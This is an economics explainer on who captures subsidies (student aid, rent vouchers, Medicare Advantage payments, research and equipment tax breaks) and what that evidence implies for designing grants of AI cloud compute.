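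Nicholas Turner (2010), in *Who Benefits From Student Aid?*, found that colleges cut discounts by about a dollar for every dollar of tuition tax relief families could claim. The relief went mainly to middle- and upper-middle-class families. He studied 190 four-year colleges before and after Congress introduced two tax credits in 1997 and a tax deduction in 2001. The government had designed its aid form so that the credits wouldn't make families look richer, so the cuts were probably deliberate. One aid director said of families with a $1,500 credit, "I don't think that I can ignore that."

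The survey had no reliable record of who claimed the relief, so Nicholas Turner calculated what each family was entitled to. Other researchers estimated that 63% to 74% of eligible families claimed it. The rest may have lost part of their discount without receiving any relief. Families who did claim often had to wait about eight months for the money, and students seem to have borrowed more to cover costs in the meantime.

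Nicholas Turner couldn't determine what the colleges did with their savings. They may have spent the money on salaries, buildings, or bigger discounts for students who got no tax relief. Bigger discounts would have helped those students, but the students the tax relief was meant to help would still have lost out.

### Why the estimates differ

The loan and grant figures are not directly comparable because students have to repay loans. The subsidy in a loan is only its extra value over the student's next-best option. If a dollar of federal loan is worth 20 cents more to a student than a dollar of private loan, a 60-cent tuition increase is three times the subsidy. Students who could not borrow elsewhere may value the federal loan much more. Black and Denning report that an earlier increase in undergraduate loan limits, from $2,625 to $3,500 for many first-year students, raised graduation rates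 and later earnings. Those students may have been better off even after paying higher tuition.

The share of aid that colleges capture also varies by type of college. Kelchen cites estimates by the economist Christopher Lau that for-profit colleges capture about 57 cents of each extra dollar of federal grants, and community colleges, which are public and cheap, about 37 cents. The community college figure is well above Lesley Turner's for public colleges, and the two methods are so different that it's hard to say which figure is more accurate. Both sets of estimates suggest that public colleges capture less than the private colleges with the most pricing power. Selective private colleges have that power because they turn applicants away and students don't see nearby colleges as substitutes for them.

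Colleges can see both Pell Grants and eligibility for tax relief, so a difference in information can't explain why they captured so much more of the tax relief. They may have done so partly because they want low-income students more than middle-class ones. Nicholas Turner's sample also leans towards selective colleges, which Lesley Turner found captured much of their students' Pell Grants too.

How much buyers know about price and quality matters just as much. Black and Denning suggest that universities find it easier to raise graduate prices because prices vary widely within a university and applicants struggle to judge quality. For example, universities don't have to report how many graduate students complete each programme.

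Finally, a seller can capture a subsidy by raising a different charge. Cellini and Goldin cite Bridget Terry Long's work on a scholarship scheme in Georgia. Public four-year colleges there raised the price of room and board but not tuition, so a study of tuition alone would have missed the increase.

### The 2026 loan limits

If more lending raises tuition, less lending might lower it, and the United States is now trying this. Grad PLUS closed to new borrowing on 1 July 2026. Most graduate students can borrow up to $20,500 a year from the federal government and $100,000 in total. For professional degrees such as law and medicine, the limits are $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total. Recent analyses cited by NPR suggest that the limits will affect roughly 30% of graduate borrowers.

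By mid-November 2026, a tracker at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank, listed 52 graduate schools or programmes that had reduced what at least some students pay since the student loan limits became law in July 2025. *52 Graduate Schools Cut Prices After Student Loan Caps* (Farrington, 2026) counts only 11 outright tuition cuts among them. The rest were scholarships, discounts, in-state rates or a freeze, often only for alumni or state employees.

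The University of California, Irvine, cut the price of one MBA by $30,000 and another by $48,000, according to College Help Guide (2026). Both now cost $99,000, just under the new limit on total borrowing, much as Japanese solar panel prices gathered just below the subsidy thresholds. Wayland Baptist University cut graduate tuition at its main campus by more than 35%, as Suzanne Blake (2026) reports in *Are Trump's student loan caps actually lowering the cost of college?*

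The count of 11 may be too strict, because a scholarship that every student gets is effectively a tuition cut. Santa Clara University's law school left its tuition unchanged but guaranteed a renewable $16,000 scholarship to every student it admits, according to *Making higher education affordable again*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*.

However, the tracker can't show what the limits caused. As Cooper (2026) explains in *Introducing AEI's Graduate School Tuition Cut Tracker*, it catalogues reductions, so it omits programmes that kept or raised their prices. Cooper also supports ending Grad PLUS. AEI had counted only 10 programmes when Jessica Blake (2026) wrote *Are Loan Limits Driving Down College Costs?* in August, but some of the growth since then may come from a more thorough search.

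Students who can replace federal loans with private ones put less pressure on universities to cut prices. *Nowhere to turn* (Krupnick, 2026) reports that many private lenders are wary of students in fields that may not pay well. Universities may have to cut prices most in those fields, or they may lose students.

Kelchen warned well before these limits that evidence from aid increases may not hold for cuts, particularly large ones, and now expects tuition to fall only slightly, if at all. Even Jeffrey Denning, who co-wrote the Texas study, told NPR that price cuts were possible but not certain. A better test would reverse the Texas study by checking whether prices fall further in programmes where many students used to borrow more than the new limits allow. That will take at least another year or two of price data.

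### When a cloud company could do the same

A cloud company that knows which customers hold grants has some of the information a college aid office has. To use it as colleges do, the company must also negotiate prices with each customer. It could then offer discounts to groups without grants and withhold them from groups with grants. Like students, grant holders couldn't tell from their own offers whether they had been denied a discount.

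Research groups could ask another supplier, and an hour on a given chip is much easier to compare across suppliers than a master's degree is across colleges. The college evidence therefore applies best to groups locked in to one cloud, much like students who would lose credits by transferring halfway through a degree.

Timing also matters, because colleges decide on discounts after they have seen the student's other aid. A funder of AI compute could avoid this by having research groups agree on a price with the supplier before the supplier learns whether they have a grant. This would be harder in a scheme that pays the supplier directly, unless the funder negotiated the prices itself.

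The form of the grant may matter even more. A compute scheme that paid the whole bill without a firm limit would let cloud companies raise prices, just as Grad PLUS let universities raise tuition, while a fixed-dollar voucher is more like a Pell Grant.

Colleges wanted to enrol students who only just qualified for Pell Grants, so they gave them extra discounts. A cloud company may likewise favour researchers who could become large customers later. But a nonprofit college that captures aid may spend it on other students, while a cloud company has much less reason to spend captured subsidies on other researchers.

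Lesley Turner's method could largely settle who captures the subsidy in an actual compute grant scheme. The funder would have to set grant sizes by a published formula with a cutoff and collect invoices from applicants on both sides of the cutoff.

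## Evidence from housing: vouchers, rents and slow supply

Housing supply, like the supply of AI compute, takes time to grow. A city can't add many flats within a year, and in some cities scarce land or strict planning rules keep supply tight for much longer. Eriksen and Ross (2015), in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, use supply elasticity estimates of 0.60 for Miami and 5.45 for Wichita. If every tenant got a small rent subsidy and the demand elasticity were 1, the basic formula would give landlords about 63% of the money in Miami and 16% in Wichita.

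The American rent voucher also works much like a compute voucher, with landlords in place of cloud companies.

### How the ceiling can become the price

About 2.3 million low-income families in the United States had a housing voucher in 2016. A family typically pays 30% of its income towards rent and the local housing authority pays the rest, up to a ceiling. The ceiling is usually close to the 40th percentile of local rents, the level below which 40% of homes rent.

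Suppose a family earns $1,000 a month and the ceiling is $900. The family pays $300 whether the rent is $700 or $900, so the landlord of a $700 flat could ask for $900 without giving the tenant a reason to leave. Above $900, the family pays every extra dollar. The think tank CBPP, which supports vouchers, calls this a safeguard in *Vouchers Can Help Families Afford Homes, With Little Impact on Market Rents*, because it gives the family the same reason as any other tenant not to overpay. Below the ceiling, where the family lacks that reason, housing authorities are supposed to compare the rent a landlord requests with rents for similar homes.

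Collinson and Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, studied how landlords responded to changes in the voucher rent ceiling. In 2005 the government corrected its rent figures with data from the 2000 census. It had relied on crude updates for years, so the corrections were large and mostly reflected old errors rather than new trends in rents. The official rent fell by 7% in the quarter of areas with the lowest revisions and rose by 24% in the quarter with the highest.

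Over the next six years, each extra dollar on the ceiling raised voucher rents by 46 cents, but the homes and neighbourhoods improved by only about 5 cents' worth. The other 41 cents bought no visible improvement. Because the authority pays only the increase in rent and not the full dollar, the seller's share was 41 of the 46 cents, or about 89%.

That figure would be too high if landlords made improvements that didn't appear in the records. In homes that voucher holders occupied throughout, rents rose by only 15 cents per dollar. If unrecorded quality explained the whole difference, the seller's share would be about a third. Collinson and Ganong checked this with an earlier change, in 2001, when the government raised ceilings in 39 metropolitan areas. Voucher holders there had answered a survey about mould, cockroaches, broken heating and similar problems. Rents rose by 47 cents per dollar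 and quality by a statistically insignificant 4 cents. The quality estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that landlords spent most of the money on repairs. The 15-cent figure may also be low because housing authorities can more easily refuse an increase when they know a home's previous rent.

In 2011, after a court settlement, the government replaced the single voucher ceiling for metropolitan Dallas with one for each ZIP code, which cut some ceilings by 20% and raised others by 30%. Landlords adjusted rents here too, by 57 cents for each dollar of change in the ceiling, but rents fell in cheap areas as well as rising in expensive ones. Families who moved ended up in better neighbourhoods than before, most clearly on violent crime, while movers in nearby Fort Worth, which kept a single ceiling, did not. Counselling for some of the Dallas families may explain about a fifth of the gain.

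The reform had no net cost to the government because most voucher holders lived in the cheap areas where rents fell. A 2016 federal rule required ZIP-code ceilings in 24 metropolitan areas, according to a journal published by HUD, the federal housing department.

Raising the limit on voucher payments does little for tenants whom landlords turn away. Aliprantis, Martin and Phillips (2019), in *Landlords and Access to Opportunity*, tested how landlords treated voucher holders before and after the limit rose by $450 a month in high-rent neighbourhoods. Most landlords screened voucher holders just as they had before.

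### What tenants without vouchers pay

Collinson and Ganong measured the rents of voucher holders. Other researchers have studied whether vouchers raise rents for everyone else, and their estimates range from no increase to a total increase larger than the cost of the vouchers.

The Housing Assistance Supply Experiment of the 1970s offered payments to every household with a low enough income in Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana. Eriksen and Ross report that overall rents did not differ significantly from those in similar cities without the payments, and that landlords made more repairs so that their homes would qualify. But the payment did not depend on a household's actual rent, so a family that found a cheaper home could keep the saving, which a modern voucher holder usually can't.

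Susin reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing*, which compares rent growth between metropolitan areas with many vouchers and those with few. Susin estimated that vouchers had raised poor households' rents by an average of 16% in the 90 biggest areas. Poor households without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more in rent, while the vouchers were worth $5.8 billion to recipients, so poor households as a group lost $2.4 billion. Landlords gained about $1.41 from unsubsidised tenants for every dollar of subsidy.

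A seller's share above 100% is possible if recipients respond to prices much more strongly than other tenants do. But Susin compared rents in 1974 and 1993, and the quality of cheap housing changed a good deal between those years. Rents may also have risen for other reasons in areas with many vouchers.

Eriksen and Ross dealt with both problems by following 8,388 individual homes from 1997 to 2003. Between 2000 and 2002 the government increased the number of vouchers by an average of 18% in the areas they studied, but the increase varied widely between cities. A 10% increase in vouchers raised the average rent by 0.07%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

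The average combines rent increases for some homes with decreases for others. Since families pay the same for any home below the ceiling, those who get a voucher tend to leave cheap homes for ones priced near the ceiling. A 10% increase in vouchers raised rents by about 0.4% for homes within a fifth of the ceiling, and lowered them by about 1% for homes more than a fifth below it. In cities where supply was inelastic, rents near the ceiling rose by 2.3%. Eriksen and Ross did not find these effects when they reran the analysis on rents from before the expansion, so the effects probably don't reflect an existing trend.

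This is better evidence than Susin's, but it doesn't show that landlords gained little. Chicago got about 4.4 extra vouchers for every 1,000 rented homes, a 16% increase. At the programme's average cost in 2010, roughly $680 a month per family, those vouchers cost about $3,000 a month. Landlords would gain that much if the rent on all 1,000 homes rose by 0.3%, or $3 each. Eriksen and Ross's overall estimate implies that a 16% increase in vouchers raises rents by about 0.1%, with a 95% range from about −0.3% to 0.5%, so landlords could have captured none of the subsidy or all of it.

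Fischer, writing in HUD's journal, gives a reason to expect the lower end. Most people who get a voucher already live somewhere, so vouchers add little to the number of homes in demand. Vouchers can still increase demand for better homes, which is the pattern in Eriksen and Ross's data.

### Rent subsidies outside the United States

American vouchers reach only a minority of eligible families. Many European countries pay a housing benefit to everyone who qualifies, so the subsidised share of the market is much larger there.

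In France, the share of private tenants receiving housing benefit rose from 27% in 1989 to 44% in 1998, after a reform opened it to all low-income households, including students. *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* (Fack 2006) compared rents for the poorest quarter of households with rents for the next quarter. Each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rents by 78 cents, while housing quality improved slightly at most. A companion article in French, *Pourquoi les ménages pauvres paient-ils des loyers de plus en plus élevés ?*, estimates that landlords absorbed 50% to 80% of the benefit.

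Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien's *The Long-Term Impact of Housing Subsidies on the Rental Sector* (2022) follows the French market until 2016. Tenants in urban areas with over 100,000 people generally get €15 to €40 a month more in subsidies than tenants in smaller ones, so the study compares areas not far above that size with areas not far below it. Subsidies pushed up rents most in the late 1990s. After 2000, rents for one- and two-room flats stopped responding significantly, and the number of one-room flats grew, mainly through new building. For larger homes, supply did not respond and the higher rents lasted. Overall, tenants without a subsidy also paid higher rents.

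The British evidence comes from cuts to housing benefit. Changes in 1996 and 1997 reduced the maximum benefit for new claimants, and Gibbons and Manning (2006), in *The incidence of UK housing benefit*, estimate that landlords bore between 60% and two thirds of the loss through lower rents. For a broader set of cuts in 2011 and 2012, *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2019) finds instead that tenants bore about 90% of the loss. Their benefit fell by an average of £8.31 a week and their rents by less than £1. The paper compares tenants whose benefit was cut at different times, depending on the month their claim had begun.

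Landlords bore much more of the cut for two groups of tenants. They bore 36% for single people aged 25 to 34, who lost the right to a subsidy for a flat of their own, and 40% for large families, who lost the allowance for a fifth bedroom. Many of the single people moved into shared housing. Brewer and colleagues argue that these tenants had more housing than they strictly needed, so they were more willing to give some up. The cuts of the 1990s also fell on tenants with high rents, which could explain why Gibbons and Manning found that landlords lost so much.

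Until 2011, a British tenant whose rent was below the ceiling could keep up to £15 a week of the difference. If this reward had made tenants bargain harder, rents should have risen when the government abolished it as part of the cuts, but they fell by about 80 pence. This gives no sign that the reward had held rents down, though the evidence is weak because landlords and tenants may already have been adjusting to the larger cuts due nine months later.

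The most precise estimate comes from Finland. In *The Incidence of Housing Allowances*, Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2022) studied a 2015 reform that replaced a ceiling on rent per square metre with a ceiling on total rent. Allowances for very small flats rose by about €70 a month more than those for mid-sized flats. Each extra euro of allowance raised the relative rent of the small flats by about one cent, with a standard error of 2.6 cents. The comparison would miss a rent increase that affected both sizes equally, though the allowance for mid-sized flats changed much less.

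### Why the shares differ so much

The subsidised share of the market can't explain the gap between France and Finland. About 30% of private tenants in Finland received the allowance, not far from the French figures, yet the estimates are 78 cents for France and one cent for Finland.

A better explanation is how much new demand the money created. The French reform let students leave their parents' homes and look for flats of their own. In Finland, the recipients in the study already rented, and the extra money did not lead them to move into small flats. Rent grants for students in central Jerusalem fit the French pattern, as they brought many more students into a small area. Brewer and colleagues cite research by Sayag and Zussman in which landlords captured four fifths of the grants, and students who got no grant paid more too.

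Supply determines how long the higher rents last. Fack measured the French effect before builders had caught up with demand, and the later study shows that they eventually did for one-room flats. An estimate from the first few years of a subsidy may therefore overstate sellers' long-run gains, but only where sellers can increase supply.

Landlords can also gain without any new demand if tenants don't care about the price. This is probably how they gained when American voucher ceilings rose, since voucher holders' homes barely changed. In Finland, rents exceeded the ceiling for more than 80% of recipients, so most of them had to pay any rent increase themselves and had good reason to resist it.

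Whether landlords know who has a subsidy may also matter. The French research institute IPP, in *Housing benefits*, argues that landlords capture more of the subsidy in France because students are easy to recognise and most landlords receive the benefit directly. In Britain before the 2011 cuts, the state paid the tenant in about 80% of cases, and landlords had no regular contact with the agency. That fits the low British estimate, but Gibbons and Manning's higher figure comes from the same country, so landlords' knowledge can't be the main reason.

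### Paying for buildings instead

If rent subsidies raise rents because supply responds slowly, a government could pay for new homes instead. CBPP defended a proposed expansion of vouchers partly by arguing that the same bill would fund more than enough homes to offset the added demand.

Subsidised homes add less to the housing stock if private owners would have provided some of them anyway. Sinai and Waldfogel (2005), in *Do Low-Income Housing Subsidies Increase the Occupied Housing Stock?*, find that each government-financed home in the United States adds only a third to a half of a home to the total, because the private market provides fewer. Private supply shrinks less in populous markets and where many eligible families lack a subsidised home. According to Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, Eriksen and Rosenthal (2010) also found that subsidised construction crowds out private housing.

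New public homes lower rents, and private owners respond by providing fewer homes. In the simple competitive model, the share of publicly financed supply that remains as a net addition is e_D / (e_S + e_D). Sellers capture the same share of a subsidy when every buyer receives it. Public building therefore adds the most housing where private owners respond least to rents, which is also where vouchers would raise rents most.

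Taken literally, Sinai and Waldfogel's estimate implies that landlords would capture a third to a half of a general rent subsidy. That range is only a rough guide, because subsidised and private homes are not perfect substitutes and the study counts some homes rented with vouchers as government-financed. Vouchers seemed better than public projects at reaching people who would otherwise have had no home of their own.

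Subsidised building avoids pushing up rents, but it can add fewer homes than it funds if some replace homes that private developers would have built anyway. Existing landlords lose from the extra competition. Builders and landowners may still keep part of the subsidy, and the number of homes built doesn't show how much. Similarly, a public supercomputer adds less to total computing capacity if cloud companies respond by buying fewer chips.

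### Looking for the same effects in compute

The housing studies suggest checking what unsubsidised research groups pay, particularly for the types of compute that voucher holders rent. An average over all cloud prices could hide the effect of vouchers, as it did with American rents. If vouchers let groups move from old chips to new ones, the price of new chips might rise while the price of old ones fell. A researcher could compare what the same chips cost at approved suppliers and elsewhere, before and after a scheme expands.

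The second test is whether a funder's invoices rise for the same chip on the same terms when it raises the maximum hourly rate it will pay. Comparing the same chip and terms would rule out better quality as the explanation, which in housing required a survey about problems such as cockroaches and mould. The funder could also use its old invoices as a benchmark. A similar benchmark may have limited rent increases in homes with an earlier voucher tenant.

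A single ceiling for all chips would resemble a single ceiling for a whole metropolitan area. Suppliers of old chips could charge well above the market price, while recipients might still be unable to afford the newest chips. Separate ceilings for each chip would be closer to the Dallas reform. But if a chip's market price fell and its ceiling didn't, a supplier whose customers pay nothing below the ceiling would have little reason to cut its price.

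## Evidence from health insurance: subsidies paid through a few large sellers

Unlike tenants with rent vouchers, who can choose among many landlords, compute funders will more often deal with a few very large sellers. The closest well-studied case is American health insurance.

Medicare is US public health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can choose a private plan instead, through Medicare Advantage. The government then pays the private insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, however much care that person uses. The insurer must cover everything the public plan covers, and it may also charge a premium or offer extras such as dental care. More than half of people on Medicare now have a private plan, according to *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027*.

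### An extra dollar in 2001

Cabral and colleagues based their estimate of a 54% buyer's share on a law that Congress passed in December 2000. Until then, each county's payment had largely followed past public Medicare spending there. The law set minimum payments of $525 per member a month in urban counties and $475 in rural ones, which raised payments in 72% of counties. Where the minimum applied, insurers received about $600 more per member a year.

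The researchers compared counties that got large subsidy increases with counties that got small ones or none. Premiums in the two groups had moved in parallel for four years, then diverged in February 2001, the first month the regulator let insurers change them. By 2003, premiums had fallen by 45 cents for each extra dollar of subsidy. Better benefits, mainly lower charges for seeing a doctor and more coverage for hearing aids, were worth another 9 cents. The 95% range for the 54-cent total is 37 to 71 cents. Members' ratings of their plans didn't improve, so insurers probably didn't spend the rest on quality improvements that don't appear in the records.

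Part of the missing 46 cents may reflect higher costs. A lower premium can attract people who need more care than existing members do. This raises the insurer's average cost, so the insurer can't pass on the full dollar without losing money. Cabral and colleagues measured this effect, called selection, by checking how the average cost of people in public Medicare changed as others left for private plans. They estimate that a perfectly competitive market would have passed on only 85 cents, so selection explains about 15 of the 46 cents.

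Market power seems to explain most of the remainder. Premiums fell by 13 cents per dollar in counties with one insurer and by 74 cents in counties with three or more. But the law changed payments, not the number of insurers, and counties with few insurers also had smaller populations, so something other than market power may explain part of this difference.

Sellers may have gained more than 46 cents per dollar of subsidy, because insurers with market power also profit from the extra members who join when premiums fall. Under Weyl and Fabinger's formula, if buyers receive 54% of the subsidy, sellers could gain anywhere from 46 cents to a full dollar. Hospitals and doctors may have taken some of that gain by charging insurers more.

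### A smaller share in later years

In *Who Benefits when the Government Pays More?*, Duggan, Starc and Vabson (2016) studied the same programme from 2007 to 2011 and found that the buyer's share was only about one eighth.

The study uses a lasting effect of the same law, which made the minimum payment about 10.5% higher for counties in metropolitan areas of at least 250,000 people. It compares counties in areas above and below that size. Insurers in the larger areas received about $69 a month more per member, but members' expected costs were only $8.30 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate rules out a buyer's share of 49% or more.

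The extra money attracted new insurers. The larger areas averaged 1.8 more insurers than the smaller areas, which averaged 5.4, and the share of people with a private plan was 13 percentage points higher. Nearly half of that increase came from plans that didn't need a network of doctors, which made them cheap to launch.

Insurers in the larger areas also spent about $6 more a year on local television advertising for each person on Medicare, roughly doubling the average, but advertising can't account for much of the missing money. If 22% of people on Medicare had a private plan, the extra payments came to about $180 a year per person on Medicare, and the added television advertising used less than 4% of that.

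Share prices give a rough idea of insurers' profits. In April 2013 the government announced higher payments than investors had expected, and the market value of four big insurers rose by $2.7 billion. Duggan and colleagues estimate that the unexpected payments were worth $12.4 billion in revenue over time, which implies that shareholders gained about 22 cents per dollar of unexpected payments. That figure depends heavily on a guess about what investors had expected.

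### What insurers earn on the whole programme

*Can Health Insurance Competition Work?* (Curto, Einav and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Medicare Advantage creates gains of $217 per member a month. In the paper's main figures, $129 of this goes to insurers and $88 to members, which puts the insurers' share at 59%. The paper also gives an estimate of about two thirds for that share, which matches a narrower measure of members' gain, $63.

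These estimates come from a model of the bidding system that Medicare introduced in 2006. The government announces a benchmark for each county, and each insurer then bids the monthly price at which it would cover an average person. If the benchmark is $800 and the bid is $700, the insurer gets $700, plus $75 that it must spend on extra benefits for the member. The government keeps the other $25. An insurer that bids $820 gets $820, but the member pays $20 of it.

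Most insurers bid below the benchmark but well above their costs. Curto and colleagues estimate that an insurer loses about 9% of its members if it raises its monthly bid by $10. An insurer with 100 members would then collect an extra $910 a month from the 91 who stay. The increase reduces its profit only if it was making more than about $100 a month on each of the nine who left, so it has little reason to accept a much smaller margin. The estimated margins exclude fixed costs, and they aren't an independent finding because the researchers fitted the model to cost data from three large insurers.

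### Why one programme gives such different answers

The two-thirds figure describes the whole programme, while the other two studies measure who receives an extra dollar of subsidy. When Curto and colleagues simulate a $100 increase in every benchmark, members' average gain rises by $83 a month and insurers' profit per member by only $4. Insurers' total profit rises by about 69%, mostly because membership grows by 64%.

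Members do much better in that simulation than in Duggan and colleagues' data, partly because the simulation keeps the set of plans fixed, so no new insurers or extra advertising can absorb the money. The simulation also leaves out plans without doctor networks, which accounted for nearly half of the extra enrolment that Duggan and colleagues found in the larger areas.

The ranges of the two direct estimates overlap between 37% and 49%, so chance could explain part of the gap between them. Cabral and colleagues also used the stronger method, because they followed the same counties before and after payments rose. Duggan and colleagues mainly compared different counties, though they found similarly small effects in a check that used counties above the minimum payment.

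The share of counties at the minimum with any members in private plans had also risen, from about one in five around 2001 to nearly all by 2007. The later payments drew in insurers whose plans were less generous. Humana, which already operated in most markets, passed on 19% of the extra money, while all other insurers together passed on almost nothing. New members may still value having more plans to choose from, a benefit that a comparison of costs would miss.

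Other estimates fall between the two. The Incidental Economist's *A revealing study of Medicare Advantage competitive bidding* cites research finding that members got 34 to 38 cents of each extra dollar added to the benchmark. *Association Between the Medicare Advantage Quartile Adjustment System and Plan Behavior* reports that higher payments from 2017 to 2021 lowered premiums but did not change most benefits, the number of plans or enrolment. With established insurers, buyers seem to receive roughly a fifth to a half of each extra subsidy dollar.

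Both direct studies found that members gain most where insurers compete. Duggan and colleagues found that insurers passed on nearly all of the subsidy in the most competitive fifth of markets and little elsewhere. But the number of insurers is a poor measure of competition. In the larger areas, the new insurers stayed small, and the three biggest kept about the same share of plans sold.

### When a seller sets its own subsidy

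A Medicare Advantage insurer can't raise this year's benchmark by bidding more, because the government sets it before insurers bid. But in the Massachusetts scheme that Jaffe and Shepard studied, the subsidy rose with the price of the cheapest plan. Tax credits on the national insurance marketplaces work similarly, but follow the price of the second-cheapest plan in a middle tier of cover.

Suppose insurers A and B have 1,000 members each, and each member costs $300 a month to cover. A charges $400 and B charges $420. The state pays $350 towards either plan, so members pay $50 for A or $70 for B. A is considering raising its price to $410.

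If the subsidy stayed at $350, A's members would have to pay $60. If 50 of them switched to B and 80 gave up insurance, A's monthly profit would fall from $100,000 to $95,700, so A would keep its price unchanged.

Now suppose the state promises to keep the cheapest plan at $50. When A charges $410, the subsidy rises to $360. A's members still pay $50, so none gives up insurance. B now costs $60, and the same 50 people switch. A earns $110 on each of its 950 remaining members, or $104,500, so the price increase raises A's profit.

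The state spends an extra $20,000 a month ($10 for each of the 2,000 members), and A gains only $4,500 of it. B earns $6,000 from its new members, and B's existing members save $10,000. With fewer rivals, A would lose fewer members and have more reason to raise its price.

Insurers can influence their payments through the illnesses they record as well as through prices. Medicare pays more for members with more recorded illnesses, and private insurers have recorded illnesses more thoroughly than public Medicare does. Curto and colleagues looked at people with polyneuropathy, a nerve condition that seldom goes away. The condition was recorded again the next year for 58% of those with private insurers, compared with 45% of those in public Medicare. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* cites an estimate by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, that this kind of recording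 added about $40 billion to payments in 2025.

### The end of the enhanced tax credits

A temporary increase in the marketplace tax credits expired at the end of 2025. Enrolment fell by 13%, from 22.1 million people in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). Millions of people faced increases in what they paid, often by double- or triple-digit percentages. The Trump administration attributes the drop to its measures against fraud.

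KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that enrollment fell 15% on the federal marketplace but only 6% on state-run marketplaces, some of which partly replaced the lost credits. This suggests that the lost subsidy caused some of the drop, although state-run marketplaces differ in other ways.

These figures don't show the seller's share. A household's payment can rise because its credit shrank, because the insurer raised its price, or both. Finding out who bore the cut would require knowing what insurers would have charged if the credits had continued. The cut could have raised or lowered their prices. Insurers have more reason to keep prices down when customers pay more of the bill, but healthy people are likely to drop out first, which makes the remaining customers more expensive to cover.

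### Three clouds in place of three insurers

Three sellers can still pass on most of a subsidy, as the 74-cent figure shows. The number of sellers each buyer can realistically choose from matters more than the number in the market. A research group whose data and code are tied to one cloud is more like someone in a county with one insurer, where premiums fell by 13 cents per dollar of subsidy. A funder that buys credits from a single cloud puts all its researchers in that position, unless it negotiates a good price first. Adding small suppliers to an approved list will help only if researchers are willing to use them.

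The insurance figures apply best when a cloud company quotes a separate price for the scheme. Every Medicare Advantage member is subsidised, so insurers set their prices with the subsidy in mind. But the three hyperscalers sell mostly to companies without research subsidies, so a small voucher scheme will hardly change their ordinary prices.

Insurers also bear risk, since they get the same payment whether a member stays well or needs an operation. A cloud company bills for the hours a customer uses, and an hour costs it about the same whoever the customer is. Selection should therefore matter much less than in insurance, and competing clouds with spare machines should pass on nearly the whole subsidy. When their machines are full, competition no longer keeps them from raising prices. Insurers seldom face such a hard limit on capacity, because they can take on members without buying scarce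 chips.

Einav and Levin argue that insurers earn high margins because they have market power and their customers respond weakly to price. Health plans are hard to compare because they differ in doctors, charges and benefits. Research groups can compare GPU-hour prices more easily, but they have little reason to when a scheme pays the whole bill.

Curto and colleagues simulated a change meant to strengthen price competition among insurers. Members would get the whole gap between the bid and the benchmark instead of 75% of it, and the government would cut the benchmark by $25 a month. Insurers would bid lower because each dollar off the bid would attract more members than it does now. Public spending per member would stay the same, insurers' profit would fall by $28 a month per member, and each member would gain $32 a month.

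A fixed-dollar compute voucher already rewards groups for finding a cheaper cloud. A scheme that pays for a set number of hours up to a maximum rate could do the same by letting groups spend any savings on extra hours. In Britain, rents didn't rise when tenants lost a similar reward, which gives some reason to doubt that such rewards would hold down prices. But a research group starting a new project can choose another cloud more easily than a family can move house.

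The funder should base the maximum rate on what customers outside the scheme pay. If it used the average of quotes from three approved cloud providers, any one provider could raise the maximum by a dollar if it quoted three dollars more.

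## Evidence from research funding and equipment subsidies

Computing power is an input to research, like a scientist's time, and it comes from expensive machines, like factory equipment. Economists have studied who gains from subsidies for research and for equipment. Research funding seems to raise scientists' pay, because training more scientists takes years. Tax breaks for equipment seem to affect equipment prices much less, at least where buyers can import what they need.

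### Research money and scientists' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used American survey data to measure how pay changed when the government spent more on research. Pay rose significantly, especially in fields with military uses, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such increase. This makes it more likely that government money caused the rise, since a general boom in engineering would have raised their pay too.

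Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how much research a subsidy produces may be 30% to 50% too high. If those estimates treat every extra dollar as extra research, roughly 23 to 33 cents of each dollar went into higher pay. Forbes ASAP says "most" of the money went into higher pay, which is more than these figures support.

Companies without government funding also had to pay their engineers more, so they could afford less research. A large enough compute subsidy could similarly raise pay for the engineers who run large clusters, whom AI companies also want to hire.

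The Dutch government lowers the cost of research staff through the tax system. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2013) followed firms there from 1997 to 2004. When the share of researchers' wages that the state covered rose by 10%, those wages rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run.

The staff's share of the extra money depends on how much of the wage the state already covered. If the state had been covering 20% of a €100 wage and raised this to 22%, the wage would rise to €102 and the state would spend another €2.44, so staff would get 82% of the extra money. If it went from 40% to 44%, the wage would rise by the same €2 but the state would spend another €4.88, so staff would get 41%.

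Better pay may lead more people to train as scientists, but only if universities make room for them. Romer (2001) argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that subsidising the demand for scientists fails if universities don't expand the supply.

### Tax credits for equipment

Goolsbee published another study in 1998, *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, on how equipment prices respond when companies can take part of a machine's price off their tax bill. Using American data on 22 types of equipment, he found that a 10% tax credit raised prices by as much as 7%, and that prices stayed higher for a long time. Sellers would then capture up to 70 cents of each dollar of the credit.

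Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, doubted that a 10% credit would raise equipment prices by 7%. They estimated that the credit would increase American investment by about 6%. Because the United States accounted for about 21% of world investment, world demand for equipment would grow by little more than 1%. Prices would rise by 7% only if the world supply elasticity were below 0.2, much lower than the 0.60 for housing in Miami.

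One study tested whether there is a world market for equipment, using prices from 12 rich countries between 1971 and 1992. Measured in dollars, prices moved almost one for one across countries. The exception was the United States, possibly because its statisticians adjust prices for improvements in quality, particularly in computers. Changes in a country's tax breaks had no noticeable effect on what its companies paid for equipment.

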